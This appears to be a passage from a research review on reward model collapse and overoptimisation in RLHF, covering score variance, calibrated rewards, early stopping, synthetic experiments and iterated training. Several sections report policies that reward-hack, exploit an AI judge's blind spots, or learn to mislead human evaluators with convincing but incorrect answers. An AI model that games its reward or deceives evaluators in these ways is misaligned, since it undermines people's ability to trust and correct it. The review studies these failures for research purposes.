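Razin and colleagues quantify how much closely spaced scores slow a policy's learning. The time the policy needs to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance in scores among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Shrinking every gap between scores tenfold divides V by 100 and makes this minimum time about 4.6 times as long.

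The experiments used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, a gold reward model, and a copy of the gold model that ranked all responses in the same order but separated their scores less. On a common scale, V was 0.11 for this copy and 0.63 for a reward model trained on the policy's own responses, although that model ranked only 66% of pairs of those responses correctly. True quality rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate copy than with less accurate models. Across the reward models tested, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with V and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

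The theory suggests that collapse speeds up learning, and these results do not show that it slows learning down. The common scale sets the variance of scores across all prompts to 1. When scores lie between 0 and 1, a fully collapsed model gives every prompt the same average score, so all of that variance lies within prompts and V takes its highest possible value. If the policy's own responses receive the same spread of scores as the ranked ones, the policy should therefore learn quickly from a collapsed model, at least until ties become common. But fast learning isn't always good. Razin and colleagues also found that true quality levelled off sooner with learned reward models than with the true reward, and could fall if training continued.

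Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, deliberately polarise the scores. For each group of responses, their method finds the scores with the greatest variance that keep the same average and never reverse the order of a pair. The new scores take at most three distinct values. If four equally likely responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, their new scores are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.

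The researchers used these scores with GRPO, which divides by their standard deviation, so the extra variance alone has no effect. Any benefit must come from the new shape of the score distribution. In this example, the advantages change from 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4 to 0.99, 0.99, −0.77 and −1.21. The researchers trained Pythia policies against two reward models, with four runs for each combination of method and reward model. After the same number of steps, policies trained on the adjusted scores had a higher true reward, as judged by a stronger reward model.

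This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that polarised scores harm open-ended prompts, because the method polarises scores for every prompt and still helped. The method does not collapse the scores completely, since a prompt with mostly good responses keeps a higher average and so gets more top scores than one with mostly bad responses. The researchers also measured average reward, which would not show whether the policy's answers had become less varied.

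### Giving every prompt the same spread on purpose

Two other methods deliberately give every prompt the same distribution of rewards. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the starting policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for every prompt, the same pattern that −1/z produces in a fully trained reward model.

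The reason for spreading rewards evenly from 0 to 1 is mathematical convenience. The exact solution to the KL-penalised problem rescales each prompt's probabilities by a constant that is normally too hard to estimate. With evenly spread rewards, this constant is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, so the policy can learn from single scored responses instead of pairs.

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, the method raised the pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO reached 30.2%, and two other methods that learn from pairs reached 26.1% and 22.3%. If Song and colleagues are right, an even spread of rewards should suit programming problems badly, because they have right and wrong solutions. But the methods differ in more than the spread of rewards, so the comparison does not show that the even spread itself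 helped.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a similar transformation. Their calibrated reward is the probability that a response outscores a random response from the starting policy, with a tie counting as half a win. They show that training on this reward with a KL penalty gives the policy with the best trade-off between win rate against the starting policy and KL divergence from it. They also report that calibration reduced reward hacking and improved win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness.

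Whether collapse is harmful therefore depends on what engineers want from the policy. If they want its answers to beat the old ones as often as possible, the margin of each win doesn't matter, and the rewards for every prompt should have the same spread. Collapse is harmful if they want to raise average quality on a scale where naming the wrong capital is much worse than telling a slightly duller story, because it removes information about how large the gap between two answers is.

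Even for win rates, collapse can lose useful information. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers to a factual question are right, and a reward model gives all the right answers one score and all the wrong answers a lower one. The calibrated reward is 0.75 for each right answer and 0.25 for each wrong one. A reward model that has collapsed to an even spread gives the right answers different scores, so the policy learns to prefer some of them for no good reason.

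### Is the stopping point arbitrary?

Using held-out loss to decide when to stop is a good answer to the criticism that early stopping is arbitrary if the problem is reward overfitting, but only a partial one if the problem is collapse. When labels are noisy, the held-out loss should start to rise as the network memorises individual labels, which is also when disagreement among the labels stops protecting it from collapse. But if the labels are clean, the held-out loss can keep falling as the scores collapse, so it wouldn't show when to stop.

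Comparing the spread of scores on held-out factual questions with the spread on open-ended ones would be more direct. Someone would have to label these prompts by type, but prompt-aware training requires labels for far more prompts.

Held-out accuracy can choose the wrong stopping point too. In their experiments on simulated robots, Hong and colleagues tried one, three and five epochs in each round of reward learning. For each robot, the ordinary loss had the same learning rate whether they chose its settings by the policy's return or by the reward model's accuracy, so only the number of epochs differed:

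| Robot | Epochs chosen by return | Accuracy | Return | Epochs chosen by accuracy | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 89.1% | 2,724 | 3 | 89.4% | 2,621 |
| Ant | 1 | 85.6% | 2,918 | 5 | 87.9% | 2,751 |
| Hopper | 5 | 92.1% | 1,325 | 3 | 93.2% | 745 |

Choosing the number of epochs by accuracy meant training too long for Ant and not long enough for the other two. The smaller differences in return could be noise, but Hopper's return fell by 44%. The robots' reward models train repeatedly on new data as the policy changes, so these epochs are not equivalent to epochs on a fixed language dataset.

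Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found a similar mismatch in language models. They trained reward models for between 2 and 5,730 steps to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, then used PPO to train T5 language models against them. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. The experiment in effect compared many stopping points by the quality of the final policy, and its results suggest stopping reward model training before accuracy peaks.

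Chen and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting in the most accurate reward models. Differences in reward variance could explain only some of the results. The best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones, while the best one for factuality gave less variable rewards. The judges were three other reward models with accuracies of 70% to 78%, hardly better than the most accurate reward models in the experiment, so their errors could account for some of the apparent decline.

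Song and colleagues do not test their claim that early stopping may leave useful features unlearned. The claim is plausible because a second epoch at a low learning rate improved reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. But this result only counts against stopping after exactly one epoch, and engineers who monitored such a benchmark would have kept training. Early stopping has an unavoidable drawback only if the spreads collapse before the reward model has learned the useful features. Testing this would require tracking both the spreads and the model's learning over the same training run.

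### The word-count experiment

The evidence for the prompt-aware utility comes from a task where Song and colleagues knew the true reward, because they defined it as a response's length in words. They took questions from LongForm, a dataset with long answers, and truncated each answer to make eight responses of different lengths.

Each question was randomly assigned to be open-ended or closed. Response lengths were spread almost evenly from 10 to 80 words for open-ended questions and clustered around 30 and 60 words for closed ones. An extra sentence in each prompt indicated the question's type by requesting either an open-ended answer or a short or long one. There were 8,192 questions for training and 16 for testing.

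Song and colleagues trained a reward model based on DeBERTa V3, a pretrained network for analysing text, with five objectives. Four each applied one utility to every prompt: z, log z, −1/z or log-sigmoid. The fifth, a prompt-aware objective, used z for closed questions and −1/z for open-ended ones.

All four fixed utilities led to collapse. With z, the scores for both types of question clustered near 0 and 1, and with −1/z, they were spread evenly. The prompt-aware utility polarised the scores for closed questions and spread them evenly for open-ended ones. These patterns appeared on both training and test questions, so the reward model had learned to recognise the type of a new prompt.

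This result is easier to interpret because questions were assigned to the two types at random. A question's subject was therefore unrelated to its type, and the two groups differed only in the extra sentence and the lengths of the responses. But real prompts do not include a sentence stating their type, and recognising it from ordinary wording may be much harder. The task also suited the chosen utilities, because the two patterns of length closely resembled the two patterns of scores that z and −1/z produce.

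The prompt-aware scores are still not proportional to the true reward. Because the best response to every prompt scores 1 and the worst scores 0, a difference of 30 words changes the score by about 1 point on a closed question but only about 0.43 on an open-ended one. A reward model that scored responses in proportion to their length would be right for both types of question without having to distinguish between them.

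When Song and colleagues trained a reward model with the log-sigmoid utility, the score distributions for different prompts converged gradually, so stopping early might have left more suitable spreads than training to the end. They call their prompt-aware method superior to early stopping, but they did not compare it with an early-stopped reward model or train a policy on any of their reward models.

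The labels in this experiment also contained no errors. With human rankings, a prompt-aware reward model could still memorise mistakes if it trained for too long. Choosing the right utility would change the spacing of the model's scores, but it wouldn't lower a response that a labeller had ranked too high. Engineers would therefore probably need early stopping as well.

### The missing comparison

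A direct test would train four reward models on the same human rankings, with at least four responses to each prompt:

| Utility | Fully trained | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every prompt | Neither remedy | Early stopping alone |
| Prompt-aware | New utility alone | Both remedies |

Each early-stopped model would need its own stopping point, because models trained with different utilities may learn at different speeds. To measure calibration, researchers could ask many people about the same held-out pairs and compare the share who prefer each response with the model's predictions, separately for factual and open-ended prompts. Song and colleagues' utilities do not all define a probability, so the researchers would first have to fit a conversion from score gaps to probabilities for each model.

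The researchers would then train policies against all four models and judge the policies by human preference or with a gold reward model. Using both PPO and GRPO would help separate the effects of scale and shape, since GRPO removes differences in scale between prompts. They would also need to tune the KL coefficient for each reward model, because otherwise a difference in the overall size of the scores could look like a difference in quality. Training another reward model with shuffled prompt types would show whether any improvement came from matching utilities to prompts or just from mixing two utilities.

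Hong and colleagues partly tested this with their adaptive loss. They tuned the number of epochs for both the ordinary and the adaptive loss. When they chose the settings by return, the adaptive loss still gave returns 6% to 28% higher on the three robots. In a second set of experiments, which compared sequences of 25 actions instead of single actions, its returns were 4% to 16% higher.

Changing the objective can improve results even when the number of epochs is well chosen, but there is little evidence that it allows longer training. On Ant, the adaptive loss did best with five epochs and the ordinary loss with one, but the adaptive loss used a fifth of the learning rate, so the total amount of training was similar. The experiment also had nothing equivalent to factual and open-ended prompts.

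Zhu and colleagues addressed another part of the question by comparing iterative data smoothing, which softens the labels, with ordinary training stopped early. They evaluated the resulting language-model policies, but they kept the Bradley-Terry utility and did not compare the spread of scores between types of prompt.

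## What small synthetic experiments can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from experiments in which researchers chose the true reward. This lets them measure exactly how far a policy has gone wrong, which human judgements rarely allow, but their choices determine which failures can occur.

In a simple example from Gao and colleagues, the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow normal distributions with the same variance. If training selects responses with a higher learned reward, their true reward rises by half as much on average. Anyone who studied only this model would therefore conclude that too much optimisation is wasteful but harmless. In the team's experiments with language models, however, the true reward fell, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation.

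### Bandits and small decision problems

A bandit experiment can isolate the cause of a failure. Zhu and colleagues set every arm's score and controlled how often the data compared each pair, so when the fully trained model preferred a worthless arm, a stray label had to be the cause. One such case disproves the idea that training to the lowest loss is always safe. The proof by Kwa and colleagues that a small KL divergence can hide a large failure is also a counterexample to a general claim. Neither result needs a large model, because a counterexample disproves a general claim at any scale. However, these counterexamples don't show how often the failures happen in practice.

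Bandit experiments leave out generalisation, which a real reward model relies on to learn from pairs that people compare only once. Their timings therefore don't translate into steps or epochs for a language model. The order of learning is more likely to carry over, with the model learning patterns that many labels support before it memorises isolated labels.

### Rewards defined by a simple feature

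In Song and colleagues' word-count experiment, the reward model also has to read text and score new prompts. The scores collapsed under every fixed utility even though the labels contained no noise and the true reward was easy to learn, so collapse doesn't require noisy labels or a difficult task.

The experiment's simple design makes this result clear and suits questions about the spacing of scores, but it is a poor test of overoptimisation. Human preferences combine many qualities, and a reward model may learn some of them and miss others. Word count is a single quality that a network can learn almost perfectly, which leaves a policy few errors to exploit. Even a policy that padded every answer would be behaving correctly, because the experiment defines longer answers as better.

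### The assumptions behind gold reward models

A gold model is closer to practice because its preferences are complicated and it can judge any text. Its first weakness is that it is itself a neural network, often with the same origins as the models it judges. All of Gao and colleagues' reward models, including the gold one, used the GPT-3 architecture. If the gold and learned models both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers gains gold reward too, even though a person might see no improvement. The team lists correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not transfer.

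Errors shared by the learned reward model and the gold model are unlikely to explain the finding that true quality rises and then falls, since they would tend to hide a fall rather than create one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports the same pattern with learned reward models from the Pythia family and a gold model that a different research group trained on human preferences. The exact KL divergence at the peak is less reliable, because shared errors could inflate the gold score, which would make the measured stopping point too late for real users.

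The choice of gold model can also affect which remedy looks best. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar results on ordinary test data can give very different rewards once a policy is trained against them. Training a policy against one reward model sometimes failed to improve the policy's score under another trained on the same data. A remedy that succeeds under one gold model might therefore do worse under an equally plausible one. Repeating the experiment with a second gold model, preferably built on a different pretrained network, would be a useful check.

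#### Labels that are too consistent

Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They had tried choosing the winner at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, but the results were noisier. In the ensemble experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random, because people often disagree at about that rate.

How a synthetic experiment labels its pairs matters a great deal for collapse. With consistent labels, training favours ever wider reward gaps for every pair. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random limits the best gap to about 1.1, but the limit is the same for a right and a wrong capital city as for two nearly equal stories. Human annotators disagree mostly on close calls, so experiments with uniform noise can test whether a remedy resists random mistakes, but not whether it preserves the difference between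 clear and ambiguous preferences. Choosing each winner with the probability the gold model gives it would test this better.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared simulated labels with human ones. They built a simulator from 13 language-model annotators, each with its own instructions, and reversed a quarter of the resulting labels. They then trained policies on labels from this simulator, from people and from a single GPT-4 annotator.

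Win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued with both the human labels and the noisy simulated ones. They did not fall with the single GPT-4 annotator, although it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Someone who relied on this annotator would have concluded that much longer optimisation was safe. It also rated best-of-1,024 sampling much higher than PPO, but people preferred the PPO policy.

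Consistent labels do not always prevent a decline, since Gao and colleagues saw one without any label noise. Many of their reward models were far smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model that Dubois and colleagues started from, which may explain the difference. The overoptimisation seen with a gold model also occurs with human data, but when it occurs depends on how the labels vary.

The simulator was better for comparing methods than for training a policy to release. Across eleven systems, the rankings from the simulator and from people had a correlation of 0.98. But this is how often people preferred the policies' answers to those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003:

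| Labels used for PPO | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| None (starting policy) | 44% |
| Noisy simulator | 43% |

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence about these remedies. The eleven systems ranged from an untuned model with a human win rate of 6.5% to GPT-4 at 69.8%, and differed mainly in training method and underlying model. Two ways of regularising a reward model might differ by only two or three percentage points, and nobody has shown that the simulator correctly ranks systems that close.

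#### Outputs that no person reads

Unlike people's judgement, the gold model's standard stays fixed however much the policy changes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged whether a policy's answers were correct before and after RLHF. The trained policies' answers were more convincing but not necessarily more correct. On question answering, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward model made for the task and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

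A gold model cannot reveal this kind of failure, because the better answer is defined as the one it scores higher. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the gap between labels and what people want as their main limitation. Their experiments can show how well a remedy recovers a fixed standard from limited comparisons, but not whether the final policy is truthful. Human evaluators may miss the same problem unless they have a reliable way to check the answers.

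### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Most of these experiments train one reward model and then one policy, whereas developers often repeat the process with new comparisons. Gao and colleagues predicted that extra rounds would raise the final gold score but did not test this.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with data from AlpacaFarm. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled one as preferred. They trained a new reward model on these labels for five epochs, then used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy with 6,000 steps of PPO. Most reward models had 70 million parameters, and some had 160 million. They ran nearly every configuration eight times.

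Overoptimisation declined over the rounds. In the first round, gold scores became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, they stayed positive even at high KL divergences if every round restarted from the original fine-tuned policy. The gap between learned and gold reward also narrowed, though it never closed. Most methods gained little after the third round.

The best results came from pooling the comparisons from every round. This gives the last reward model four times as much data, so part of the benefit may come from the extra data rather than from repetition. But the researchers also tried using only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or a sample of 1,000 from all the rounds. Both did much better than the first round, so collecting comparisons of the current policy's outputs helps even when the amount of training data stays the same. The improvement may still be unusually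 large, because the first reward model was probably very weak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly improved on chance.

Restarting the policy mattered as much as retraining the reward model. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy could not recover from overoptimisation. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

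This result may be compatible with Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds, which assumes that the policy keeps moving away from its starting point. The formula divides a fixed distance into shorter stretches, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, long enough to overoptimise badly. A policy that stopped near its peak in each round might continue safely without restarting. Wolf and colleagues say early stopping matters more if the policy does not restart.

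Even a modest increase in reward model size changed one of the conclusions. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores of models from different rounds was no better than using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, this average and the more cautious worst-case score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they nearly matched the results from pooling the data.

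#### When retraining reinforces mistakes

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a failure that can occur over repeated rounds of RLHF, which they call "alignment collapse". The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and those responses then dominate the next round's training data. By the time the reward model corrects one error, the policy is already moving towards another. This is a different problem from giving every prompt the same spread of scores.

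One synthetic experiment used a policy that searches a ten-dimensional space for a single narrow peak of true reward. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent examples. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away. Enlarging the layers to 256 units largely removed the problem. Keeping all past examples also brought the policy close to the peak, but keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help.

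Their remedy lowers the policy's reward for a response that the reward model overrates. The correction is larger when training the reward model on that response would change its score more. The true reward is unknown in practice, so they also propose an estimate based on the reward model's last update. If that update lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated, and the policy receives a penalty for it.

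They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy over 500 rounds, with one prompt in each. A language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Version of the correction | Corrected policy preferred | Standard policy preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Estimates them from the last update | 242 | 201 | 374 |

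The first version has an unfair advantage because it uses the source of the labels when choosing responses. The second is more realistic, but its lead is small and comes from a single training run. The comparison shows only that the standard policy finished behind, not that it got worse over the rounds. The "true" reward in this test was the probability that a frozen copy of the same Llama model assigned to a response, which is very different from human approval. The researchers also trained only the reward model's final layer. This limited the reward model's capacity, and limited capacity made collapse most severe in their smaller test.

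Together, the two studies support some findings from single-round experiments. Larger reward models and more comparisons still help, and the results of both studies support keeping old data. But a fresh reward model does not repair a badly overoptimised policy, which a single-round experiment could not have shown.

### What changes in large training runs

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give useful details of a large reward model. To score helpfulness, they trained a network with the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the labels by judging every pair four times. The table compares this with some of the smaller experiments:

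| Reward model | Parameters | Comparisons | Epochs | Comparisons per million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' GPT-Neo test | 1.3 billion | 1,280 | 10 | 1 |
| Wolf and colleagues' first round | 70 million | 1,000 | 5 | 14 |
| Largest model in the ensemble tests | 1.3 billion | 46,000 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek's helpfulness model | 671 billion | 66,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

Large reward models can have less data for their size than small ones. DeepSeek's had a tenth as many comparisons per parameter as the GPT-Neo model that collapsed, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to have stopped it memorising its labels. Training for only one epoch more plausibly prevented this. During a single pass, every comparison is new to the model, so the loss measured just before it trains on that comparison is also a held-out loss. The model can lower this loss only by learning something that applies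 to later comparisons. The collapse theorem assumes that the model has fitted every ranking, which is far from the case here.

Training for a single epoch does not fully rule out collapse, because when labels are clean, wider score gaps also lower the loss on new comparisons. DeepSeek's labels are probably relatively clean, because the team kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1, a filter that removes close calls as well as noisy labels. Since the data consist of pairs, a prompt-aware utility would not change the fully fitted scores.

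The theorem does not cover other kinds of reward. Some developers ask a language model to grade responses against a rubric, so the scores do not come from maximising a sum over score gaps. Where a program can check the answer, engineers may not need a learned reward model. Doing without one removes reward overfitting and collapse, but the policy can still game the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy can learn to get high scores from an AI judge by exploiting its blind spots. A program that checks only the final answer also gives full marks to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

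### What laboratories report

The clearest remedy in recent laboratory reports is to limit how long a policy trains against a learned preference reward. DeepSeek-R1's last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and the team used preference rewards only in the final 400 because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. If this stage kept the earlier batch size of 512 responses, the reward models scored at most about 205,000, fewer than the 256,000 that InstructGPT's policy generated in 2022. The team used rules to check answers in mathematics, coding and logic.

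Even with this limited exposure, DeepSeek-R1's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 over the last stage. This gain probably overstates the reward model's quality, because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the reward model's training data with a prompt in ArenaHard's format. The team did not compare 400 steps with other lengths in its main results, so 400 steps worked for this model but is not necessarily the best length in general.

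Amazon's researchers follow the same principle in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes an eight-stage recipe for a model with 106 billion parameters. They put the rewards that are hardest to game first and RLHF last, to shorten the time that a policy can exploit a weak reward. RLHF raised the model's score on the creative-writing part of a newer version of ArenaHard from 38.6 to 53.0, but another model built from the same base scored 60.3. The team says some of its conclusions come from experience rather than controlled comparisons, and it does not report a run with the stages in a different order.

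According to Lambert's textbook, the larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B have followed recipes like DeepSeek's. These recipes roughly separate prompts by type, giving a right-or-wrong reward to problems with checkable answers and a graded reward to other requests. This resembles the distinction Song and colleagues wanted, but it comes from using different rewards rather than changing a utility function. A question about New Zealand's capital might still share a reward model with a request for a story, unless someone writes a check for the answer.

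No public report appears to show reward collapse in a deployed reward model. None appears to rule it out either, because laboratories do not publish the distribution of their reward models' scores for different types of prompt. There is no public evidence that a laboratory has trained a deployed reward model with a prompt-aware utility. The use of the one-epoch rule and short preference stages is well documented, but it does not show that they work better than the alternatives.

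### Measurements that would connect small tests to large runs

The most useful missing measurement is also one of the cheapest. A laboratory could take a fixed set of ranked responses to factual and open-ended prompts and score them at several points during ordinary reward model training. With four responses to each prompt, it could calculate

(r_2 − r_3) / (r_1 − r_4)

The gap between the second- and third-highest of four scores, as a share of their total range, stays the same if all the scores for a prompt shift or stretch together. For a factual question with two right and two wrong answers, scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 give 0.89. For four stories, scores of 0.9, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.15 give 0.33. If the values for these two types of prompt converged during training, that would be direct evidence of collapse. If they stayed apart through the first epoch, the theorem would matter much less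 for current practice.

The measurement has to compare rewards for responses to the same prompt. Wolf and colleagues compared the overall distributions of learned and gold rewards, which reveals differences that an average hides. But two reward models can have identical overall distributions and still give high scores to different responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, comes closer by plotting the rewards for individual prompts at early, middle and late stages of training. During that training, the policy's behaviour changed and the rewards for many prompts became more uniform. Holding the responses fixed would show what changes in the reward model itself.

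Another test could make small experiments more useful for predicting the results of large ones. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Laboratories could check this with models of increasing size, using the same held-out comparisons and a gold model from an unrelated family. If the relationship held at larger sizes, engineers could use held-out loss, which takes little compute to measure, to estimate how far a policy could safely be trained. Otherwise, they would know not to rely on it alone.

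Human evaluation could then test the final policies and need not be very expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have people judge one model's responses to 805 instructions. Measuring a difference of two percentage points between two policies, with a standard error of one point, would take about 5,000 instructions per policy, which would cost about $1,500 at the same price. The evaluation should include some questions with verifiable answers, and checkpoints from before and after the expected peak, so that researchers can tell whether quality fell or people only became worse at judging it.
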